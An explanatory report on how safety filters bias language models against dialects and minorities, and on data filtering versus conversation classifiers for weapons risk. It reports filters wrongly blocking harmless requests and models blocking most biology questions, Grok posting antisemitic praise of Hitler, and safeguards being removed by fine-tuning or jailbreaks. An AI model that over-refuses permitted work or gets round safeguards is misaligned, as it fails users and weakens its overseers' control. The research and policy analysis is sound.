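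When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 documents deleted by the blocklist by topic, only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Others were about science, medicine or law. The blocklist was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In a sample that the researchers read, 36% of the deleted documents mentioning the word "gay" were inoffensive, and some deleted pages discussed same-sex marriage.

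The 42% figure is less precise than it looks. Dodge and colleagues identified dialects with a classifier built from tweets. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English to check C4 documents that the same classifier had picked out. The speakers recognised features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names.

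More recent filters use classifiers instead of a blocklist, but the imbalance remains. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters for language, toxicity or quality on a large collection of web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream English.

The blocklist removed a large share of the text in African American English, and the text that remains may also represent the dialect badly. The native speakers thought that 51% of the C4 documents with features of the dialect were probably not by native speakers. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. They judged about 29% of the documents inappropriate for a model to generate, although they often disagreed about this.

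### Why detoxified models got worse at African American English

Methods that act on a finished model can have the same problem. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four of these methods to GPT-2: fine-tuning it on harmless comments, steering its activations away from toxicity, combining its predictions with a second model's, and having it write ten continuations and returning the least toxic.

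All four methods reduced toxicity, but they damaged text by and about minorities more than other text, as measured by perplexity (lower is better). Steering the activations multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in standard English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority. Without the method that uses a second model, perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for standard English. With that method at the highest strength tested, it was almost 400 times as high.

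Picking the least toxic of ten continuations doesn't change the model, so the model's perplexity stays the same. But human raters found that continuations picked this way, like those from the other three methods, were more likely to stray off topic when the prompt was in African American English.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that all four methods depend on. People who don't know the dialect often mislabel comments written in it as toxic. Many truly toxic comments are aimed at minorities, so a classifier can learn to treat the word "Muslim" itself as a sign of toxicity. The stronger the detoxification, the more the model avoids both the dialect and words like "Muslim".

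### Unequal errors in current filters

GPT-2 is an old model, but commercial filters still make these mistakes. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In one experiment, they changed only the group mentioned in a sentence, for example from a majority to a minority, so any change in the hate-speech score must come from the group term.

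All five services gave higher scores to sentences that mentioned lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender people. The effect was smaller for women and Black people, and terms for Latin Americans often scored lower than "white". OpenAI's service was the least biased overall.

Google's text moderation service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although only half were toxic. On a test set whose hateful statements mostly contain no slurs, Perspective API, also from Google, wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Welbl and colleagues used Perspective API to filter training data, so their low toxicity scores may not reflect implied hatred.

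Dialect affects the filters on image generators too. *Not Safe for All* (2026) compared five varieties of English and found that one text filter wrongly blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English, a variety spoken by many Mexican Americans, 28 percentage points more often than those in standard English. Another safeguard wrongly blocked about 44% of harmless prompts in African American English, compared with about 20% in standard English. Adding a similar number of typing errors to standard prompts did not explain the difference. However, the difference was close to zero for Indian English, and one other safeguard blocked under 1% of harmless prompts in African American English.

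In languages other than English, a filter can flag harmless text because of the script it is written in. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open-weight filter from July, reports that a non-Latin script alone raised a text's "unsafe" score. The filter's developers added training examples to break this association, but it still caused the main type of error in those languages.

A successor, the multilingual version described in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), performed better but still unevenly across languages. On 29,053 answers in 17 languages, its average F1 score was 83.1 out of 100. Its scores for European languages, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic were within 4.4 points of its English score, but it scored only 73.9 for Thai and 64.2 for Hindi. It wrongly flagged 1,482 harmless answers and missed 360 harmful ones. Since 16.6% of the answers were harmful, those errors amount to about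 6% of the harmless answers and about 7% of the harmful ones.

Some models' safety guardrails fail more often in English than in other languages, which leaves English speakers less protected. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found this in an analysis of 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages. The test may partly explain the result, because the harmful prompts were written in English and may have become less effective in translation.

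### Prejudice that post-training leaves in place

Post-training can stop a model from expressing prejudice openly without removing the prejudice. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested this in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) by giving models statements in African American English and standard English without mentioning race. One statement began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy". The models then had to describe the person who made each statement.

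The researchers measured how much more strongly a model associates an adjective x with the dialect using the average

(1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> log [p(x | a<sub>i</sub>) / p(x | s<sub>i</sub>)]

where a<sub>i</sub> and s<sub>i</sub> are prompts that contain the two versions of statement i, and n is the number of statements. If the model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.4% after the dialect version and 0.2% after the standard one, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A model that treats both versions alike scores zero.

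Across 12 models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the adjectives most associated with African American English included "dirty", "lazy" and "stupid". These associations were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded in surveys of Americans since 1933. They also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time if the statement was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for speakers of African American English and 22.8% for speakers of standard English.

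To test the effect of post-training, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. When they asked about African Americans explicitly, the average rating of the models' adjectives rose from −0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When they used only text in African American English, the rating did not change significantly (−1.15 to −1.03). Larger models also showed less prejudice when the prompt mentioned race, but more when it contained only the dialect.

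The likely reason is that developers filter open racism out of the training data and the people who rate answers mark it down, but few of them check how a model reacts to dialect. The two models may also differ in ways besides human feedback, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate its effect. Still, polite answers about race don't prove that a model treats people equally.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B. The models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, on a scale from 1 to 5. The size of a gap is the average difference between the two versions' ratings, divided by the standard deviation of the differences. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

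When the models rated each tweet separately, most gaps were small or medium. All three rated tweets in African American English as less articulate, with effect sizes of about 0.6 to 0.7. The gaps generally grew when the models rated both versions side by side. DeepSeek-V3's average effect increased by 52%, and its effects were large for every trait except determination. Employers may therefore get more biased results if they ask a model to rank applicants against each other than if they ask it to score each one separately.

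Labeling each tweet's dialect widened the gaps in side-by-side comparisons further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier finding by Hofmann and colleagues that models hide open prejudice. But the labels named the dialect, whereas Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans, so the two tests aren't directly comparable. All three models also date from 2024, so the results may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

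The effect extends beyond English and beyond race. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) gave models descriptions or writing samples of a dialect speaker and a standard German speaker and asked which one was, for instance, uneducated or careless. According to Kondapally and colleagues, the models judged speakers of some German dialects more negatively.

Users can also get different answers depending on how they reveal their identity. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, collected over 24,000 answers about gender, race, religion and politics from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. Some prompts included the statement "I'm Black Male", while others gave the instruction in African American English. Stating a Black identity made the models refuse more often. When prompts used only the dialect, refusals fell almost to zero, but the answers were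 more negative, especially about politics and religion.

The image filters in *Not Safe for All* blocked more dialect prompts, but these models refused fewer. A separate filter and a model's own refusal training can therefore make opposite errors about the same speakers. However, Haq and Saldías used only one artificial sentence for each dialect, so real speakers might get different results.

Post-training could even add to the prejudice. Haq and Saldías cite research showing that reward models, which score answers during this stage, often favor standard English and are about 4% less accurate on African American text. A developer who trains a chatbot to score well on such a reward model would teach it to favor standard English too.

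### Rebalancing data and swapping group terms

A developer can try to correct bias in the training data by rebalancing it, which means changing how much text comes from each group or source. Dodge and colleagues counted words with positive or negative associations in C4 paragraphs that mentioned an ethnic group. Of these words, 73.2% were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab". A question-answering model trained on C4 was biased in the same direction when choosing which of two people was, for example, the bad driver.

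The gap of 7.5 percentage points shrank to 4.5 in New York Times articles and disappeared in Al Jazeera articles. Choosing different sources might therefore reduce the bias. Dodge and colleagues did not train a model to test this, and they expect it would be very hard to balance many groups at once this way.

Swapping group terms is more precise. If the training data contains "the surgeon washed his hands", the developer adds a copy with "her hands" so that the model doesn't learn to connect the job with one gender. The method requires pairs of texts that should be treated the same. These pairs are easy to write for pronouns but harder for dialects, because someone has to translate the whole text.

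Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give each tweet in African American English the same scores it had already given the standard English version. When the model rated tweets separately, this narrowed the gap between the dialects for about half the traits, though the paper is inconsistent about which ones. When it rated them side by side, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight. Instructions to be fair sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but their effect varied with the wording and from one run to the next.

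Training on more examples of a dialect has worked better for a narrower task. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested models that label the emotions in a text. GPT-4o-mini failed to recognise joy 3.5 to 4 times as often in African American English as in other American English. Fine-tuning that accounted for the dialect made the labels fairer without causing major errors on other text. Failure to recognise joy may be easier to correct than a model's general impression of a speaker, because people can label the right answer.

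### DALL-E 2 and reweighting

Reweighting keeps the same training examples but changes how much each one counts. The best-documented case is DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator. According to its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from the training data. To check the effect, it trained one version of an earlier image model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data.

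The filtered model produced less explicit content but was more biased. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model had drawn more men than women, and the filtered one drew almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women more often than men in sexual contexts, and that the classifiers might also be biased. It found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%.

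OpenAI explains the repair with an example about pets. Suppose a collection has 100 cat photos and 100 dog photos, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, leaving 50 cats and 25 dogs. A model trained on the remaining photos would draw twice as many cats as dogs. If training counts the error on each dog photo twice, dogs and cats have equal influence again.

With hundreds of millions of images, nobody can list every category that a filter has affected. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered collection. If P is the estimated probability that it came from the unfiltered one, the weight is

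w = P / (1 − P)

An image with P = 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, because images like it are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data. OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier, which picks up broad categories of images that the filter has made less common. A strong one might have learned exactly which images the filter removes.

After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" in the captions were both within about 1% of their values before filtering, and the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one. OpenAI acknowledged that caption words are only a rough measure of what a model draws. Reweighting undoes only the bias that the filter added, so it restores the unfiltered model's level of bias, and that model already drew too many male chief executives.

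The same limit would apply to text. The C4 blocklist kept about 58% of documents in African American English and 94% of those in White-aligned English, so giving the remaining African American English documents a weight of about 1.6 would cancel the difference. But Deas and colleagues found that the dialect made up only 0.07% of C4's documents with the blocklist and 0.11% without it. Perfect reweighting would bring it back to roughly one document in 900, and a developer who wanted more would have to find more text in the dialect.

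For DALL·E 3, OpenAI made its training data filters less strict than in the previous version. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this increased the amount of training data and reduced the bias against generating women. OpenAI could remove less data partly because other safeguards, such as ChatGPT's refusals, also blocked explicit requests.

OpenAI also changed how DALL-E 2 handled prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter", to make the results more diverse. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that users became 12 times as likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds. This change can correct a bias that was already in the original data, which reweighting doesn't do. But it works only for characteristics that the developer has thought of, and only while the developer runs the system.

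### Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025

A system prompt can quickly make a model's output worse, as happened with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" over the 4 July weekend in 2025. On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler".

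xAI began deleting the posts that day. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), the company also said it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which amounts to an output filter. Open praise of Hitler is easy for such a filter to catch, unlike unequal interview rates or most implied hatred. xAI also paused Grok's replies that evening. The next day Musk wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts.

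Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, called filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids" and said that a real fix would probably require retraining the model, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*.

On Saturday 12 July xAI apologised and blamed an update to code that feeds into the Grok bot, which it said was "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and was active for 16 hours. Dataconomy reports that the instructions xAI blamed told Grok, among other things, to "tell it like it is" and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports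 that xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

Musk blamed the model the same day. In a post quoted by Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he said it was surprisingly hard to avoid both left-wing caricature and "mechahitler". He wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, "but there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation ...", presumably referring to the training data. He expected the next foundation model, V7, to be much better.

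Both explanations can be true. An instruction to match the tone of a hateful post produces praise of Hitler only if the model has learned to write such things, but most models trained on web text probably have. The timing suggests that the instructions triggered these posts, although xAI is the only source for what the update contained. Musk's broader aim was to remove political slants in both directions, and a few sentences in a system prompt may not be enough for that.

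The new prompt allowed Grok to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective political question. But The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reported that xAI still disclosed little about its training data, and that Grok 4, the version launched that week, sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions about immigration, abortion or the Middle East. A model can pick up a slant from what it looks up, even if its training data and system prompt are neutral. The reports from that week don't include measurements of Grok's output before and after the changes, so they can't show how much any of the fixes reduced its bias.

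## How should a developer choose between filtering data and filtering conversations?

A company that runs its model on its own computers can filter both the training data and the conversations, so it mainly has to decide which to rely on. A developer that publishes its model's parameters has less choice, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without a conversation filter. In early 2026, an Anthropic employee and *Deep Ignorance*'s lead author publicly disagreed about how much protection data filtering can provide against chemical and biological weapons.

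### Why Anthropic preferred classifiers

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company decided that filtering pretraining data wasn't the right fit for these weapons. Wei granted that the method has an advantage, because if a model doesn't know much about a dangerous subject, an attacker gains very little by jailbreaking it or stealing its parameters.

But Anthropic had found that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had relatively small effects on what its models could do. Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought more research might improve those results, but probably only if the filters removed so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful for science. Anthropic wasn't sure the lower risk would be worth that loss.

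Wei also expected data filtering to become less useful as models do more of their own research with tools, since a model can look up what it never learned. Anthropic had tried to filter that kind of material too, but the filtering did not give it enough assurance. Wei thought Constitutional Classifiers protect well against misuse, adapt to different threats and are easy to update when someone finds a new jailbreak.

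Wei limited the argument to subjects where dangerous and useful knowledge overlap. Filtering might still make sense for text with few beneficial uses, or for papers about AI control, which describe how developers try to contain a model that might work against them. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues had similarly proposed removing papers that describe effective ways for an AI to deceive its developers or sabotage their work.

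### O'Brien's reply

Kyle O'Brien replied that such accounts from inside AI companies are useful, but that people should see more evidence before changing their minds about filtering. Wei had not said how much harmless scientific knowledge the filtered models lost for each reduction in dangerous knowledge. It was also unclear whether Anthropic used a simple blocklist or a filter with several stages, whether it tested the models with textbook questions or with practical tasks designed by experts, and whether it ran all these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

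O'Brien also asked what Anthropic had put in place of the removed text. Suppose a collection has a million documents, 50,000 of them about biology, and a filter removes 10,000 of those. If the developer replaces them with random documents from the same kind of source, only about 500 of the replacements will be about biology, and the model will see roughly a fifth less biology. Using 10,000 harmless biology documents instead would keep the amount the same. O'Brien said that replacing the flagged documents with extra general biology had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*. Chen and colleagues kept their collection the same size by drawing on a larger pool, but they don't mention favouring biology.

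This matters for Wei's claim about the harm to science. Some of the loss that a developer blames on filtering may come from having less biology in the training data, which is fairly easy to fix by adding textbook material. But textbook material can't replace specialised research that the filter has removed.

### What the published results support

In Anthropic's published experiment, Chen and colleagues reported a 33% reduction, which was a drop of only 2.9 percentage points. The result therefore fits Wei's description better than the 33% figure suggests. Wei didn't say whether this was one of the experiments behind the decision.

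OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, also supports Wei. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the company filtered the pretraining data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. To test the effect, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in the same way. They first trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals wouldn't hide what they knew. The two did about equally well on biology tests.

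This is weak evidence against filtering in general, because halving a dataset leaves the model plenty of text to learn from. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, tried to remove nearly all the text on its chosen subjects. The comparison also involves two different models, so other differences in their training could have hidden a small effect. Wallace and colleagues conclude only that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". They also suggest, more reassuringly, that an attacker may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text, since halving the amount made so little difference.

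O'Brien can cite *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering worked much better than Anthropic's narrow filtering did. Its blocklist flagged more harmless documents than dangerous ones, so it was broader than a filter for text directly about weapons, which could explain the larger effect. *Deep Ignorance* also measured success differently, by testing whether the model could answer questions about virology research. That is only a proxy for helping someone produce a weapon, which involves a great deal of ordinary laboratory knowledge that the filter was meant to keep.

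O'Brien and Wei also had different users in mind when they discussed how filtering could hinder science. O'Brien argued that a filtered model can keep a college-level understanding of biology, while Wei was concerned about professional research. A model could pass an undergraduate exam and still be useless to a virologist, and none of the published experiments measured how well a filtered model helps working scientists.

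The token filtering tested by Rathi and Radford might reduce the loss, but their models were much smaller than commercial ones. O'Brien said a study of filtering across many model sizes would answer many of these questions, but a lack of computing power had delayed it. Anthropic may already have some of the relevant data, and O'Brien urged the company to publish any it has.

### How web search weakens data filtering

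A filtered model that can search the web may find the missing information and use it in its answer, just as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used information in their prompts. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to browse more effectively because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing substantially improves results on tests of biological risk.

A developer that hosts its model can reduce this problem by blocking certain sites in the search tool, screening pages before the model reads them, or running the conversation classifier on the retrieved text. These are all conversation filters, however. If a developer needs such filters anyway and they work, why should it also filter the training data?

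One reason to filter training data is that conversation filters sometimes fail or don't run. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on 14 August 2026. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with its contractors. Contractors are presumably easier to trace than the general public, but a model that had never learned the dangerous material would have kept some protection during those 11 months.

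Data filtering can therefore be a useful backup even if it is too weak to be the main safeguard. Suppose 1 jailbreak in 200 gets past a classifier, and a model trained on filtered data gives useful help in half of those cases. Then 1 jailbreak in 400 produces useful help. The benefit would be smaller if the attackers who get past the classifier are also the ones who know which papers to put in the prompt.

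A company may still decide that data filtering isn't worth adding as a backup to classifiers. Anthropic applies stronger safeguards once it believes a model can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. If data filtering makes the model somewhat less helpful for this but doesn't bring it below that threshold, the company still has to pay for the classifiers, and scientists may lose access to useful knowledge.

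### Comparing the computing costs

Let T be the computing used to pretrain a model and I the computing used to run it over its whole life. Filtering the data in *Deep Ignorance* cost 0.83% of T. If classifiers add a fraction c to the cost of running the model, the two methods cost the same when

0.0083 × T = c × I

or when I/T = 0.0083/c. With the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, that happens when running the model has used only 3.5% as much computing as pretraining it. After that, data filtering is cheaper.

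The 2026 classifiers need 3.5% as much computing as the old ones, so their estimated overhead is 3.5% of 23.7%, or 0.83%. This happens to equal the figure for data filtering, so the two methods add the same amount of computing when I equals T. Anthropic's own estimate of about 1%, based on a different model's traffic, moves this point slightly.

| Overhead of classifiers | Costs are equal when I/T reaches | Same, if data filtering requires one extra pretraining run |
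|---|---|---|
| 23.7% (2025 design) | 0.035 | 4.3 |
| 1% (Anthropic's estimate for 2026) | 0.83 | about 100 |
| 0.83% (3.5% of 23.7%) | 1 | about 120 |

The specifications of Beam, an open-weight model that the American company Reflection released in November 2026, suggest how soon a busy service would reach these points. The *Beam Model Technical Report* counts six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each training token. Running a model takes about two, because that doesn't involve working out how to adjust the parameters. So I equals T once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Beam was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so it would have to process about 71 trillion.

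The average prompt and answer in Anthropic's 2025 sample totaled about 19,900 tokens. A service handling 10 million such exchanges a day would reach the 3.5% mark in about 13 days and process 71 trillion tokens in about a year. Both would take longer if the service reused its processing of earlier parts of a conversation, as many do.

Data filtering should also take a smaller share of training compute for larger models, because training a larger model takes more compute per token while screening each token takes the same amount. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion parameters, and Beam uses 23.4 billion for each token. The same filter would therefore take about 0.83% × 6.9/23.4, or 0.24%, of Beam's pretraining compute.

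A successful service will therefore usually spend less computing on one round of data filtering than on classifiers. But both amounts are small compared with the computing the model itself needs, and the comparison assumes that the data filter never has to be corrected. The last column of the table adds one extra pretraining run to fix a mistake. The newer classifiers would use as much computing as filtering and retraining combined only after the company had spent about 100 times the computing of pretraining on running its model. Few developers would retrain a model just to remove one subject, so most would leave the mistake until the next model.

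### Correcting mistakes

Correcting a data filter takes a long time, even with unlimited money. Beam's pretraining ran for 21.9 days on 6,144 chips. Its main reinforcement learning run, in which the model practised tasks for rewards, took about four weeks on roughly 10,500 chips. A developer that found a gap in the filter after release and repeated both stages would need about seven weeks of machine time, plus time to fix the filter and run tests. By comparison, Sangfor updates its classifier within a day of confirming a threat, and Anthropic's Fable 5 patch took 18 days, including negotiations with the government.

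Developers also take longer to find mistakes in a data filter than in a conversation classifier. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that developers may not discover that a data filter has failed until the end of a long training run. They can test a new conversation classifier on recorded chats within an afternoon.

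Removing too much training data is easier to correct than removing too little. The developer can train the finished model further on the missing text, but unlearning methods often only suppress dangerous material the model has already learned. A developer that chooses data filtering therefore has some reason to filter strictly and restore useful knowledge later.

Both methods need staff as well as computing. Anthropic spent several weeks consulting experts and rewriting the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier. A data filter needs similar expertise, along with checks on every language and type of document in the collection. Conversation filters also need staff to keep watching for new jailbreaks and handling user complaints.

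The effects on users are harder to compare. If a classifier refuses 0.05% of 10 million daily exchanges, 5,000 go unanswered each day. Data filtering blocks no exchanges, but it gives every user a less knowledgeable model. Refused users know to look elsewhere, while users of a filtered model may not notice what it lacks. Rathi and Radford's filtered models sometimes gave nonsensical medical answers without indicating that they lacked the knowledge.

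Anthropic chose classifiers, but scientists still face the loss that Wei wanted to avoid. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic (2026) says in the model reports on its Transparency Hub that the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 also limit access to biology research capabilities that could be used for good or harm. For a scientist without special access, a model with virology questions blocked is about as useful for virology as one that was never trained on the subject. The advantage of classifiers is that Anthropic can loosen them without training a new model, as it did for Fable 5 in August, or switch them off for people it trusts.

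### Separate models for vetted users

O'Brien suggested a way to filter data without taking the knowledge away from scientists. The developer would pretrain one model on filtered data and make two versions of it. The general version would go straight to post-training and serve more than 99% of users. It would cover perhaps enough biology for the first year of a PhD. The developer would train the other version on the removed documents and other sensitive material before post-training, and offer it only to registered users such as biologists.

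Anthropic, by contrast, offers Fable and Mythos as the same model with different classifiers, so someone who jailbreaks Fable can reach knowledge intended only for Mythos users. Jailbreakers of O'Brien's general version would extract much less. The registered version would still need classifiers and protection against theft, but far fewer people would have access to it.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* argues that training separate filtered models would be prohibitively expensive for the most advanced models. O'Brien's plan avoids part of this cost because the two versions share most of their pretraining. If the filter removed 9% of the documents, as the strict one in *Deep Ignorance* did, training on all the removed text would add less than a tenth to the pretraining.

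Post-training could take more compute than pretraining. Beam's pretraining took about 135,000 chip-days (6,144 chips for 21.9 days), and its main reinforcement learning run took about 294,000. If a developer repeated that run for a second version, sharing the pretraining would save only about a third of the compute needed to make the second model. The saving could be larger, because Beam used an unusually large amount of reinforcement learning and a developer might be able to copy some skills from one version to the other.

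GRAM, Roland and colleagues' method with removable modules, would let a developer avoid training separate versions. Four modules allow 16 configurations, since each can be kept or removed. But Anthropic says it hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. It also warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

O'Brien's plan depends on few people needing the restricted knowledge. That seems reasonable for advanced virology, but less so for cybersecurity, where ordinary programmers have to find and fix vulnerabilities. Registering all of them would be a huge task, and leaving most out would weaken their defences, as Moussouris argued about Mythos.

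### When anyone can download the model

Open-weight developers can publish a conversation filter with their model, and careful companies may want it, but other users can leave it out. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards. Refusal training is no more secure. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell to nearly zero with little loss of ability.

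The developer also can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Casper and colleagues contrast the flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI quickly withdrew, with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing gpt-oss, but existing copies would still work.

For this reason, Casper and colleagues recommend releasing a model in stages. A developer can first offer it as a hosted service, watch how people use it, and fix the problems it finds before publishing the parameters. Conversation filters help during this period but can't protect the model after that.

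Data filtering is more durable than conversation filtering because every copy of the model lacks the removed knowledge. In the exchange with Wei, O'Brien argued that this makes data filtering necessary for open-weight models, even if not for hosted ones. By autumn, however, O'Brien (2026) warned developers in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* not to treat data filtering as a robust solution, because attackers can train the model on the missing material or put that material in the prompt. O'Brien worried that *Deep Ignorance* had painted "a too rosy picture" by emphasising what filtering could do over how attackers could get around it.

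O'Brien had also given up the paper's argument that a model adds little if its user could find the same text with a search tool. O'Brien could already write code but still got enormous help from Claude agents that ran experiments around the clock. Access to information is a poor measure of what an AI agent adds, because the agent can also do much of the work.

This change doesn't make Wei's preferred method, filtering conversations, available to open-weight developers. O'Brien wants them to invest in tamper-resistant training that would stop a model from learning dangerous material later or reasoning about it when it appears in a prompt, but says this needs new science and not just more of the known techniques. Until such methods work, a developer has to decide whether the model would be safe to publish if someone restored the missing knowledge. Wallace and colleagues assessed gpt-oss this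 way by training it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Its overall results in those areas were below those of OpenAI's hosted model o3, which contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

### What developers disclose about combining the methods

Developers say much more about how they train and test refusals than about what they remove from pretraining data. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining because of competition and copyright risks. Casper and colleagues say that model cards, the documents that describe a model at release, often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much computing the filtering took.

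According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, the company reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o, so it has disclosed that it filtered data for at least two models. Together with the comparison to o4-mini, this is more than most companies have published. But outsiders don't know how much the filters removed or how many dangerous documents they missed, so they can't tell whether gpt-oss kept its biology skills because filtering doesn't work at that scale or because OpenAI filtered too little.

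Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in September and October 2026. In its Transparency Hub summaries for these models, it mentions data filtering methods "including deduplication and classification" but doesn't say what the classifiers looked for. Deduplication, which removes repeated text, is a routine way to improve training data. Anthropic describes its conversation filters more clearly. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the same automated filters against chemical and biological weapons as the earlier Opus 5, while Opus 5.5 has broader ones. Anthropic treats all three models as able to help a person with basic training make known weapons, so any data filtering it did was not enough to rule that out.

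Reflection describes the safety filtering for Beam in a single paragraph, without saying how much text the filtering removed or how it affected the model. It describes post-training in far more detail. Reflection trained a separate copy of the model for safety, then combined that copy's behaviour with the skills of another. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the safety copy's supervised training data, and safety tasks had a 5% weight in its reinforcement learning.

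The finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These two goals conflicted during training. Reinforcement learning increased the safety copy's refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms but reduced its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%, and combining the copies reversed much of this. The figures are useful to a company that runs Beam unchanged, but they are little help in judging the risk from someone who wants to misuse it, because refusals are among the easiest safeguards to train away.

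Reflection rates Beam's effect on biological, chemical and cyber risks as "Limited", meaning Beam doesn't materially add to the threat compared with similar open-weight models. This supports releasing a model when others like it are already available. But if every developer compares its model with its rivals' latest, the risk they accept can rise with each release.

The Chinese company Moonshot published a more direct measurement of data filtering. In October 2026 it announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with roughly 3 trillion parameters (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) ("So as not to arm hackers"), Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks while trying to preserve general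 programming ability. The model scored 81% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

The filtered model failed twice as often (19% compared with 9.5%), but it still did better than Moonshot's previous model. O'Brien called the results fairly weak. The figures don't show how much further training would restore the lost ability, which matters most once the parameters are public.
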